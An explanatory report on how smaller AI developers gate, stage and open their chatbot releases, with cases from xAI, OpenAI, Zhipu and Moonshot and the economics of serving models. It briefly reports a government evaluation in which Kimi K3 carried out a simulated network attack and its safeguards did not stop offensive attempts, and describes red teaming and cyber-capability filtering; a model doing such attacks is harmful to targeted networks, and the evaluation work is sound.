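# How smaller AI developers release chatbots: restricted access, beta testing and safety obligations

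## How chatbot access is limited, and which developers count as small

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which a company trains on huge amounts of text. After training, the company can open the chatbot to everyone, to a few invited testers, to paying customers, or only to its own staff. It can also let other people download a copy of the model.

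A company with few servers and few safety staff has less freedom than a rich one to decide how many people can use its chatbot, because each conversation it hosts uses computing power and someone has to deal with whatever goes wrong. *Announcing Grok* (2023), from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, describes an example. xAI had spent about four months developing the model behind its chatbot, Grok. In November 2023 it let a limited number of people in the United States try the prototype, opened a waitlist, and asked for feedback to help improve Grok "before a wider release". It called Grok "a very early beta product" and mentioned its "small team size" when explaining why its infrastructure had to be reliable.

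A beta is a release that the developer labels unfinished and opens to users partly to learn from how they use it. Some betas admit a few dozen testers and others admit anyone with a browser, so limits on access need their own terms.

### Six levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from closed to open, based on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022. Researchers still use this scale.

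Under the most restrictive form of access, nobody outside the developer can use the model, even if the public knows it exists. DeepMind restricted its language model Gopher in this way. In a staged release, the developer opens the model in steps and uses the time between them to study possible harms and watch for misuse. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months. Staged releases can also fail, as in 2022, when Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the company began offering it only on a hosted service.

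Most chatbots fall between fully closed and fully open release. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers and people type to it through a website or an app, as they do with ChatGPT. An API (application programming interface) also keeps the model on those servers but lets other companies' software send it requests.

Downloadable access means publishing the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can run and alter the model. People usually call such models "open-weight". A fully open release adds the remaining components, including the training data and code. Solaiman's example of a fully open release is BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than 1,000 researchers built.

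| Level | Who can use the model | What the developer can see of its use | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | The developer's own staff, or some of them | Whatever it chooses to log | Yes |
| Staged | A group that widens at each step, or everyone, with a stronger version at each step | Depends on the step: logs while the model is hosted, almost nothing once the weights are out | Only until the weights are out |
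| Hosted | Anyone the developer lets in | Conversations, and the account behind each one if it requires accounts | Yes, for one user or for all |
| API | Programmers and companies with an account, and through them their customers | The requests that arrive, but little about the product or people behind them | Yes, by closing the account |
| Downloadable | Anyone who has the file and the hardware to run it | Almost nothing | No |
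| Fully open | The same people, who can also study or reuse the training data and code | Almost nothing | No |

The table shows a sharp break between the API and the download. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, explain this break by distinguishing a model from a system. The chatbot that a person uses is a system made up of a model, an interface, logs of what users do, and perhaps a filter that blocks some content. The developer controls all of these parts on a hosted service, but someone who downloads the weights gets the model and can leave out the rest.

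Releasing weights is also irreversible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot recall weights that people have already copied. Any correction it issues fixes only the copies whose users choose to install it. The framework is somewhat more credible on this point because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese developer Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), publishes weights itself. It also cautions that even a company that serves its model through an API has a limited view of what its customers finally do with it.

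A small developer has to weigh this loss of control against the cost of servers. A developer that hosts a model or offers it through an API pays for storage, hosting and maintenance. If it publishes the weights, whoever runs the model pays. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates the hardware costs at early 2025 prices. Running the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 took eight high-end chips costing about $256,000 in total, not including the servers around them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least $200,000 worth of chips, even in compressed form. So fewer people can run a large open-weight model than can download it. This barrier is weak, though, because people can rent the hardware, and smaller models derived from a large one may run on a single chip or even a personal computer.

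### Where invitations, waitlists and subscriptions fit

Solaiman treats the choice between gated and public access as separate from the six levels, which describe the technical form of a release, and none of the levels is called "beta" or "subscribers only". A developer can gate a hosted chatbot, an API or even a download. Grok's first release was hosted, and xAI limited access with a waitlist and a country restriction. The release was also a first step towards wider access, although in its announcement xAI named no test that Grok had to pass before the next group was admitted. In a staged release in the full sense, the developer decides at each step whether to continue or stop.

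Different access limits select for different users. An invited beta admits people the developer has picked, so the developer may know who they are and what they want to try. A waitlist mostly favors people who signed up early. Subscriber-only access admits anyone willing to pay, with no check of identity or purpose. One example is Zhipu's GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers. In September 2026 the company began selling the plan on Tmall, a Chinese consumer shopping site, in tiers called Lite, Pro and Max, Global Times reported. The Pro tier had gone up from 149 yuan to 538 yuan a month (about $80). The higher price may deter casual users, but Zhipu doesn't learn from a purchase what the buyer intends to do.

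Solaiman describes gating as selecting who gets access to block risky or unsuitable uses. Vetted access, where the developer checks who applicants are and why they want the model, fits this description much better than a subscription does, although Solaiman's heading for gated and public access mentions both paid and free. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes vetted access for open-weight models that pass a danger threshold but have clear scientific value. Only researchers with credentials could download them, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Solaiman warns that colleagues pass downloaded files to one another, and that people share passwords and screens even when the model is hosted. Solaiman still considers gating a useful barrier, but one that developers cannot fully enforce.

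Developers also set all of these access limits themselves and can lift them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) instead proposes tiers of access based on the user's purpose, with regulators running them.

One company can offer several levels of access at once, which makes a restriction at one level look stronger than it is. Zhipu sells subscriptions and API access and has also published weights from its GLM series. If it closes a customer's account, the customer loses access to Zhipu's servers and tools but can still run the same model elsewhere if its weights are public.

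### Testing before release, watching afterwards

Limiting who gets in is one way to reduce harm. Four other terms describe what a developer can do about the model itself.

*Pre-release evaluation* means structured tests of a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards before users get it. A test might measure how much the model helps with a cyberattack. The benchmark scores that companies publish at launch measure how capable a model is instead. For example, xAI reported that the first Grok model scored 63.2% on a coding test and 73% on a broad multiple-choice exam. In the same announcement, xAI said only that it would "work towards developing reliable safeguards" against catastrophic misuse.

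*Red teaming* is a deliberate attempt by testers to make a model behave harmfully, and it can happen before or after release. Staff at Chai, whose app lets people create AI characters and chat with them, try to get past the safety system in the live product, according to a press release from Chai AI (2026).

*Monitoring* means watching how people use a model after release to detect misuse and failures and act on them. It requires logs, which a developer can collect for a hosted chatbot but mostly cannot for downloaded weights. The developer must also be able to act on problems, including those that outsiders find. When Meta released a public demo of its language model Galactica, users quickly pointed out that it could produce disinformation. Meta controlled the demo, so it was able to take it down within three days.

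A *system card*, or model card, is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Cards vary widely in what they cover, so having one does not show that the developer tested the model for danger. In its announcement, for example, xAI described the card for its first model as a summary of important technical details.

A developer can do all four during a beta, or none of them.

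### Four measures of size

"Small developer" here means one whose staff, revenue or computing power is small compared with that of the leading AI companies. These three measure a developer's resources. A fourth measure, the number of users, indicates how many people a failure can affect. A developer is often small by some of these measures but not by others.

Chai is the extreme case of a developer with few staff but high revenue and many users. It says it has around 15 people, more than $100 million in yearly revenue and millions of daily users, which is roughly $7 million in revenue and well over 100,000 daily users per employee. Its product reaches more people than many large firms' products do. The figures come from promotional material that Chai issued while Apple was reviewing its app, so they deserve some caution, but they would have to be wrong by a very wide margin to change these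 conclusions.

Zhipu is not small by headcount, but its revenue is a small fraction of Anthropic's. The company is registered as Knowledge Atlas Technology, and its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* reported 1,094 permanent staff. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was 953.9 million yuan, or about $140 million. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) compared this with Anthropic's revenue, which was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July. That is more than 200 times Zhipu's half-year revenue doubled. Zhipu spent 2.1 billion yuan on research and development in the same six months, more than twice its revenue.

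Whether the company counts as small depends on the measure. More than 7.4 million companies and developers were using its platform by the end of June, according to 凤凰网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026), a Chinese news report on its results. Its market value briefly exceeded HK$1 trillion that month. Yet *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续* (2026), from Singapore's Zaobao, described it as small and short of resources compared with Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba.

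Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model, is harder to compare because developers often keep it to themselves. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and legislators like the measure because it gives them a number to write into a law. For an ordinary training run, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text,

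where parameters are the model's weights and a token is a fragment of a word. The word "active" matters. Zhipu's technical report *GLM-5* (2026) lists 744 billion parameters for that model, but the model uses only 40 billion of them for any one token. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the approximation above, GLM-5 would have needed some two quadrillion tokens of text to match that, which is implausible. The rule is rough, and it leaves out some later stages of training, but Zhipu almost certainly used far less computing power on GLM-5 than xAI used on Grok 4.

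xAI itself has moved from one end of the scale to the other. In 2023 it could fairly call itself small, and it conceded that models such as GPT-4, made with far more data and computing power, were still ahead of its own. By February 2025 it had released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In January 2026 xAI (2026) announced that it had raised $20 billion and had computing power equal to more than a million of Nvidia's H100 chips. SpaceX acquired it the next month, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) now counts the merged business, SpaceXAI, among the five largest frontier developers.

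Counts of xAI's users vary by source and by which services are included. xAI claimed about 600 million monthly users, counting Grok and the social network X together. Social Media Today gave about 117 million for Grok alone, and about 6.3 million paying subscribers across the two services. By any of these figures, xAI was no longer a small developer at the start of 2026, although its January announcement invited applicants to join "a small team".

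## The case for widening access in steps

A developer with a small staff will probably launch its chatbot with undiscovered flaws, so supporters of gradual release think it should start with few users. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) includes this approach in a catalogue of safety measures for people who write technical standards. As the paper describes it, the developer first opens a hosted model to a small, selected group and then admits more users in steps. This gives the developer time to watch for problems, and any flaw it missed may do less damage than it would after a full release.

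### What a small first group changes

A simple formula shows how much the size of the group matters:

expected harm = users × uses per day × harm rate × days until fixed

"Uses per day" is the average for one user, and the harm rate is the share of uses that end in harm. Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice about mixing medicines, and the advice hurts someone in one conversation in a million. Each user has five conversations a day, and the developer takes ten days to fix the flaw. With 10,000 users, the expected harm is 10,000 × 5 × 0.000001 × 10 = 0.5 cases. With 10 million users, it is 500 cases.

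A developer can't start the ten-day repair until it learns of the flaw, and a flaw takes longer to show up in a small group. Among 10 million users, this flaw would hurt about 50 people a day, so the first case would come within the hour. Among 10,000 users, the first case would take 20 days on average. But the delay does little harm. If the developer starts the repair after the first case, the small release leads to about 1.5 cases in total, and the large one to about 501. In both, all but the first case occur during the repair.

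This assumes that the beta lasts long enough for the case to occur and that someone reports it. A developer that admits everyone after two weeks without a reported problem would expose every user to this flaw.

The formula also treats all users alike, which suits accidents better than deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help breaking into a company's network may be among the first 10,000 users, and one success could do more damage than hundreds of minor accidents. Limiting access to a small group helps prevent this only if the developer has some idea of who is in the group.

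Keeping the model on the developer's own servers reduces the last term, the number of days until a problem is fixed. The developer can correct its own copies without users having to install anything, and if it has no fix, it can switch the model off. Gipiškis and colleagues note that if only a few selected customers have access at first, the developer can update or withdraw every running copy with little disruption. This matters more for a small company than for a large one, because a small company that suspends a service other businesses depend on may lose customers it needs. If it suspends a beta, it annoys a few thousand people who knew the product was unfinished.

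Supporters also argue that developers learn things from real use that they would not learn from tests, because testers mostly look for problems they expect. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of a language model that turns out to be very good at giving convincing medical advice, although nobody built it for that or checked whether the advice was accurate. A developer that notices this during a beta can assess the risk before admitting more people, and so lower the rate of harm in the next group.

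Keeping the number of users low can limit what a developer learns from them. Unexpected uses tend to appear when many different people try a model, and the first few thousand testers may be mostly programmers and AI enthusiasts. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, accepts that a staged release may not reveal every use. It recommends letting a neutral third party, such as a "staged release board", choose who gets early access. Outside auditors could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would shut them out of the next release. A board would also help a small developer that knows few people outside its field, though someone would have to pay for it.

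### How OpenAI released GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known early example. OpenAI let anyone download a weak version of the model and then published stronger ones, whereas a modern beta widens the group of users. The first version, in February, had 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November.

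In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained why it had delayed releasing its larger models. It feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts on social media. OpenAI wanted time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and it wanted to give society time to adapt. It later published the two largest versions, citing "minimal evidence of misuse", the useful applications it had seen and what it had learned from research partners.

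That evidence supports staged release less strongly than it might seem to. OpenAI could see little of what people did with the files they downloaded, so it could have missed some misuse. GPT-2 may also have been too weak to be worth misusing, in which case a full release in February would have gone just as well. Still, OpenAI used the nine months for research and gave reasons for continuing. It also published the least capable version first, which was sensible because it could not withdraw any version once released.

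With GPT-3, OpenAI instead limited who could use the model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI opened it through an API in a private beta in June 2020 and kept a waitlist until November 2021. Solaiman notes that customers could at first only query the model, not adapt it. OpenAI was small by headcount at the time, with fewer than 200 employees, although Microsoft had invested $1 billion in it the year before.

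Solaiman found that after GPT-2, other developers also closed or limited access to language models more often, especially to the most powerful ones. The models that stayed open came mostly from smaller organisations founded to be open, so small developers were on both sides of this argument from early on.

### What xAI told Grok's first users

xAI's announcement of Grok in November 2023 follows the GPT-3 pattern in outline, with a hosted model and a waitlist. After the phrase "a very early beta product", xAI added that Grok was the best it could do with two months of training, and that it expected the chatbot to improve every week with users' help.

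The announcement gives much more detail about what Grok could do than about what might go wrong. Besides the coding and multiple-choice benchmarks, xAI reported that Grok's model scored 62.9% on school maths word problems and 23.9% on a harder set of maths questions. xAI noted that the model might have seen the benchmark questions in training because they were available online. As a check, it hand-graded the model on the 2023 Hungarian national high school finals in mathematics, which were published after xAI had collected its training data. Grok's model scored 59%, compared with 55% for Anthropic's Claude 2 and 68% for GPT-4.

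This was careful work, but xAI published nothing comparable on safety. It gave no figures for how often Grok helped with dangerous requests or how easily users could talk it out of a refusal. Those figures were more relevant because xAI advertised that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. xAI did warn that Grok could produce false or contradictory information, and it listed resistance to deliberately misleading inputs as a topic for future research.

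xAI may have run safety tests without publishing them. But people on the waitlist couldn't tell, and the word "beta" told them only that the product was unfinished. The request for feedback had a similar gap. xAI wanted comments that would help it improve Grok's capabilities, and it also said it wanted tools that people of all political views would find useful. It did not ask users to look for dangerous behaviour. The limits on access would have reduced the harm from an unknown flaw, as the formula predicts, but xAI had not set up the beta in any visible way to find one.

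### GLM-5.4: subscribers before the safety assessment

Two Chinese developers released models in steps in the autumn of 2026, and both linked the steps to safety. Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reports that Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November to every subscriber of its GLM Coding Plan and to several coding platforms, including Trae and Qoder. Zhipu planned to open the API after completing a safety assessment and to publish the weights later "in a responsible way". Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026) adds that the model was also available in the company's chatbot, Z.ai Chat.

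If the assessment was meant to establish whether GLM-5.4 was safe to use, subscribers were using it before Zhipu knew whether it was. They also had little other information about the model, which appeared in their menus before Zhipu had published a full technical description or benchmark results, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).

More charitably, Zhipu may have finished its basic tests before 23 November and had only the risks specific to an API left to test. An API warrants extra care because customers can build it into products whose users Zhipu never sees, and because their software can send thousands of requests without a person typing them.

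They don't separate the API from the subscription as clearly as one might expect, though. Subscribers could use GLM-5.4 by entering its name in the settings of their coding tools, including some from other companies, and such tools also work through long tasks on their own. Zhipu also raised many subscribers' usage allowance for GLM-5.4 by half, which could only increase the "uses per day" in the formula.

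In practice, Zhipu's release to subscribers was the first stage of a staged release, open to anyone who paid, although Zhipu presented it as a product launch. Paid access can be a reasonable first stage if the developer watches closely and tells subscribers that they are part of a staged release.

The API opened on 2 December, nine days after the subscription release. Zhipu had made the API conditional on the assessment, so the timing suggests that it finished the assessment. IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* lists the API's prices and features but not the assessment's results. None of these reports makes clear what Zhipu tested or what it found.

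Xataka, a Spanish technology site, gives a commercial explanation for the order in *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. It argues that Zhipu used free models to become known and is now charging for the new one, giving safety as the official reason. The company set no date for releasing the weights, so anyone who wanted GLM-5.4 had to use Zhipu's service or wait.

Zhipu's previous release counts somewhat against this. It launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to complete safety evaluations and security hardening, as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, called it the first case they knew of in which a Chinese lab publicly justified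 such a delay on safety grounds. Xataka acknowledges that Zhipu then published the weights, though under a stricter licence than before.

A delay can both bring in subscription money and leave time for tests, so the delay alone doesn't show why Zhipu waited. Publishing the assessment would be better evidence that Zhipu had safety in mind.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing the hacking material first

Moonshot did its main safety work on Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training text and from the simulated tasks on which the model practised. The model therefore already had reduced hacking skills when Moonshot released it in its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and when it published the weights on 4 November.

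Moonshot measured the effect of the restrictions with its own test, in which a model must find and exploit software vulnerabilities. A version trained without the restrictions solved 90.5% of the problems, and the released version solved 81%. Its predecessor had solved 33%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

How large this reduction looks depends on the comparison. Filtering doubled the share of problems the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the unrestricted version had scored 57.5 percentage points higher than its predecessor, and filtering removed only 9.5 points of that gain, about a sixth. The released model still solved well over twice as many problems as its predecessor.

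Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That standard compares K3.1 Pro with all other models, including closed ones from American companies that can monitor their users and cut off their access. The comparison with models that anyone could already download may be more relevant to someone planning an attack, and if so, the increase from 33% to 81% is the main concern.

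The dates of these releases also show how short the steps have become:

| Model | Hosted release in 2026 | Release of weights | Known safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Late July, planned for the 27th at the latest | British and American government institutes published a test on 23 July |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | Planned for about two weeks later | Zhipu ran safety evaluations and hardened the model during the delay |
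| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4 November | Moonshot removed cyberattack material during training |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November | No date at launch | Zhipu promised an assessment before the API and further safety work before the weights |

OpenAI took nine months to widen access to GPT-2, while Moonshot took 12 days with K3.1 Pro. Solaiman estimates that substantial research into a model's effects on society generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. Twelve days may be enough to catch a fault that shows up in ordinary use, but it leaves little time to study effects that take longer to appear.

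Moonshot had also announced at launch that it would release the weights by 4 November. It could have postponed the release if something had gone wrong, but a public deadline makes that harder. Gipiškis and colleagues describe a different sequence, in which the developer starts with an API, looks for dangerous abilities, perhaps trains the model further, and publishes the weights only if confident that the remaining risk to society is minimal. Zhipu's plan for GLM-5.4 is closer to this, because it set a condition for releasing the weights but no date. Xataka criticises the lack of a date, but without one Zhipu remains free to withhold the weights.

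Even a short interval between steps can be useful if outsiders can test the model during it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 while it was available only as a hosted model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 was well behind the best American models, reaching on average step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for those models. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to carry out offensive operations.

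The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that Moonshot released the weights within days. The test could support that decision, since K3 was far from the frontier, but it could also have supported waiting until the safeguards worked. The interval gave the public better information before the release, but there is no sign that it changed what Moonshot did.

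### The case for publishing weights at once

Some small developers have skipped the steps. The French company Mistral was a few months old in September 2023 when it posted a download link for its first model, Mistral 7B, under a licence that allowed almost any use. It said that the version tuned to follow instructions had no moderation mechanism. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek offered its reasoning model R1 in its app and API and published the model's weights on the same day.

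Supporters of open release object to a company deciding who may use a powerful technology. Solaiman, who also takes the risks of openness seriously, describes a concern about power: only a few rich companies, mostly in Western countries, can afford to build the largest models, and their choices about acceptable content affect people all over the world. A staged release leaves that control in place, because the developer still picks the first users and decides when to admit the next group. Someone who downloads the weights needs no invitation and can keep using the model if the company raises its prices or closes.

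Businesses also value this independence. Xataka reports that the financial company Revolut had 2,000 engineers programming with GLM-5.3 on its own servers. Customers like Revolut chose the model because they could download it, and they have to wait when a release is delayed to protect other people.

Open weights also let outsiders run any test they like on a model, as often as they like, without the developer knowing or being able to interfere. Hosted access can restrict testing, and AISI and CAISI ran only some of their evaluations on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check that model's figures until the weights appeared. A developer that delays the weights to finish its own safety tests also delays any outside tests that need them.

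Outsiders can repair a model too. Users complained that DeepSeek's R1 avoided subjects the Chinese government censors. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version it had trained further to answer questions about them. It did not need DeepSeek's permission. Moonshot similarly argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software for security weaknesses, including old systems that get little attention.

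These are strong arguments, but openness gives less equal access than its supporters sometimes suggest. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, makes this point in a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026). A model with an open licence can remain out of reach for most people, because the data, computing power and skills needed to run it are concentrated elsewhere. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters, so most individuals will use it through a company's servers whether or not Moonshot publishes the weights, though publishing them does give users a choice of companies.

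The comparison with open-source software also has limits. When outsiders find a bug in a program, they can read the faulty lines and write a correction. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read like code, so outsiders mostly have to learn about the model by testing its behaviour. They may well find a dangerous flaw sooner than a small developer would, but by then anyone who wants to exploit it can have a copy of the model.

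Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous a new model is compared with those that people can already download. Gipiškis and colleagues note that if one developer releases an equally capable model without restrictions, malicious users will choose that one. In that case, a small company that delays releasing its weights gives up some of the benefits of openness and protects almost nobody. This was a good argument for releasing the weights of Mistral 7B, a small model far behind the best of its time. The argument is weaker for a model that solves 81% of a demanding hacking test when its downloadable predecessor solved 33%.

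### Why the release of weights is final

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It could delete the file there, but it could not recall the copies people have already made or see what they do with them, because a copy runs without contacting Moonshot's servers.

Most safeguards are also lost when a model runs outside its developer's servers. Zhipu said that one system screened risky requests to GLM-5.3, another monitored the model's work, and training taught the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of that training remain in a downloaded copy, and users can weaken them by training the model further, much as Perplexity changed what R1 would discuss.

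Moonshot's method should hold up better in this respect. To add a skill the model never learned, a user has to find suitable material and pay to train a very large model on it, rather than just switch off a filter. That will deter many people, but probably not a government. The method's weakness is that programming and hacking overlap. Moonshot kept the general coding skills, and the model could still solve most of the test.

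Once the weights are released, the developer no longer controls any term in the formula. It does not know how many users there are or how often they use the model. The harm rate can rise because some people will alter the model to misuse it. The days until fixed have no upper limit for a copy whose owner doesn't want the fix. AISI has called the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

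Licences give the developer back a little control. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from companies that earn more than $20 million a year by offering K3.1 Pro as a service, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Zhipu's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review from providers with more than $10 billion in revenue. Large hosting companies have reason to respect such terms, and they can monitor their own customers. Someone running a private copy to attack a network has no such reason, and Moonshot or Zhipu would be unlikely to identify them.

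## The case that limits ration computing power and sell subscriptions

Sceptics argue that developers start with small groups and paid tiers because they admit only as many people as their servers can handle, beginning with those who pay, and that any gain in safety is a by-product. Some think developers are simply making a sales decision and calling it safety. Xataka's account of GLM-5.4 leans towards this view, and Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* expresses some sympathy for "the cynics" who treat Anthropic's warnings about its own models as marketing.

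This explanation gives two reasons for limiting access: developers lack computing power, and they want revenue. A developer that lacks servers should lift the limits when it gets more, but one that wants to sell subscriptions will keep charging however many servers it has.

### Why every reply costs money

A chatbot developer's costs rise with each additional customer because the model has to do new calculations for every reply, whereas an ordinary software company can supply one more customer for almost nothing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* divides these calculations into two stages. The model first processes the whole request, usually including the earlier conversation, and stores intermediate results in memory. It then writes the reply one token at a time.

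GLM-5 uses 40 billion of its weights to write each token, and each of those weights takes one multiplication and one addition. It therefore needs at least 80 billion operations to write one token and at least 80 trillion to write a 1,000-token reply.

The processor also has to fetch the weights from memory for each new token, which can take longer than the arithmetic. But it can fetch them once and use them for many people's requests, so developers process requests in batches. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a model that runs on one processor and handles short texts. The processor time per token is whichever of these is larger:

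- fetching time = model size in bytes ÷ (requests in the batch × memory speed)
- arithmetic time = 2 × parameters ÷ operations per second

As the batch grows, fetching time per token falls because more users share each fetch, but arithmetic time per token stays the same. Once the two are equal, adding another user saves nothing and slows down everyone's replies.

Servers reach that point with fewer users when requests are long. Epoch AI calculated that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 would reach it at about 870 simultaneous users if each request contained 8,000 tokens, but at only 130 if each contained 25,000. Programming tools often send long requests because the model has to read a lot of code before changing any, so coding subscriptions put a particularly heavy load on servers.

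### How many users 1,000 processors can serve

SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on H200* tested Nvidia's H200 processors on exchanges of 9,000 tokens each, 8,000 in the request and 1,000 in the reply. When each user received 50 tokens a second, one processor handled 572 tokens a second in total, counting both requests and replies.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 of these processors, and each user sends a request every two minutes at the busiest time of day. The servers handle 572,000 tokens a second, which is about 64 exchanges. Over two minutes that makes about 7,600 exchanges, one for each user, so the developer can serve 7,600 people at peak. It can serve more if it accepts slower replies:

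| Reply speed for each user (tokens per second) | Tokens per second per processor | Time to write a reply | Users served at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 395 | 13 seconds | 5,300 |
| 50 | 572 | 20 seconds | 7,600 |
| 30 | 788 | 33 seconds | 10,500 |

SemiAnalysis never got more than 852 tokens a second out of a processor, which would put the ceiling at about 11,400 users. If 20,000 people turn up, slower replies won't be enough, and the developer has four other options:

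- **Queue.** If everyone keeps sending requests at the same rate, 72 more arrive each second than the servers can clear. After ten minutes a new request has to wait more than seven minutes.
- **Cap.** The developer can serve all 20,000 if it limits each of them to one request every three and a half minutes.
- **Price.** It can raise the price until about 8,600 people leave, or until everyone uses the service less.
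- **Refuse.** It can turn new customers away, which stops the problem from growing but does nothing about the customers it already has.

The developer could also rent more processors if any are available. At the lowest rental price that SemiAnalysis lists, $1.22 per processor-hour, an exchange in this example costs about half a cent. A person using the service at this rate for 80 hours a month costs the developer about $13. An unattended coding agent that sends a request every ten seconds costs about $150 over the same hours, so a flat monthly fee set to cover the person's use would lose money on the agent.

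These figures probably overstate the cost of services where much of each request repeats earlier text. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* reproduces figures that DeepSeek published in early 2025, which show that the company could reuse stored results for 56% of its input tokens. DeepSeek estimated that serving its models cost $87,072 a day, assuming a rent of $2 per processor-hour, which implies about 1,800 processors. It would have earned $562,027 a day if it had charged for every token at the price of its R1 model.

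Serving a chatbot can be very profitable if users pay. Free users take up the same processors but bring in no direct revenue, so a developer short of computing power has a strong reason to put subscribers first.

Large developers also ration computing power. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reported in April that major Chinese developers and cloud companies were throttling services and raising prices. An AI-generated summary attached to the article adds that Alibaba's cloud business had stopped selling its basic coding package. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic also reduced quotas at peak hours. Epoch estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. These estimates are very uncertain, but if both trends continued, demand relative to capacity would almost triple every year.

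### Zhipu's coding plan

Zhipu's record in early 2026 closely fits the shortage explanation. According to Bloomberg's *China AI firm Zhipu limits coding agent access as demand soars* (2026), the GLM-4.7 model attracted so many users that the company ran short of computing power, and from 23 January it capped daily new subscriptions to the GLM Coding Plan at 20% of the previous number. Existing subscriptions still renewed automatically. Bloomberg also notes that American sanctions restricted Zhipu's access to Nvidia's best chips, and that DeepSeek had limited its API for similar reasons the year before.

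In the January notice, Zhipu also promised to crack down on "malicious" use, according to China Economic Review's *Computing constraints force Z.ai to restrict sign-ups for new AI product*. Because the notice was about overloaded servers, "malicious" may well refer to reselling accounts or flooding the service with requests, rather than to unsafe uses of the chatbot.

The shortage got worse when Zhipu released GLM-5 on 12 February. Li and Cash (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* that Zhipu raised the plan's price for new subscribers by at least 30% that day to cope with the increase in users. Subscribers still had to queue, and replies were slow. Zhipu then asked outside companies with computing power to help, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026).

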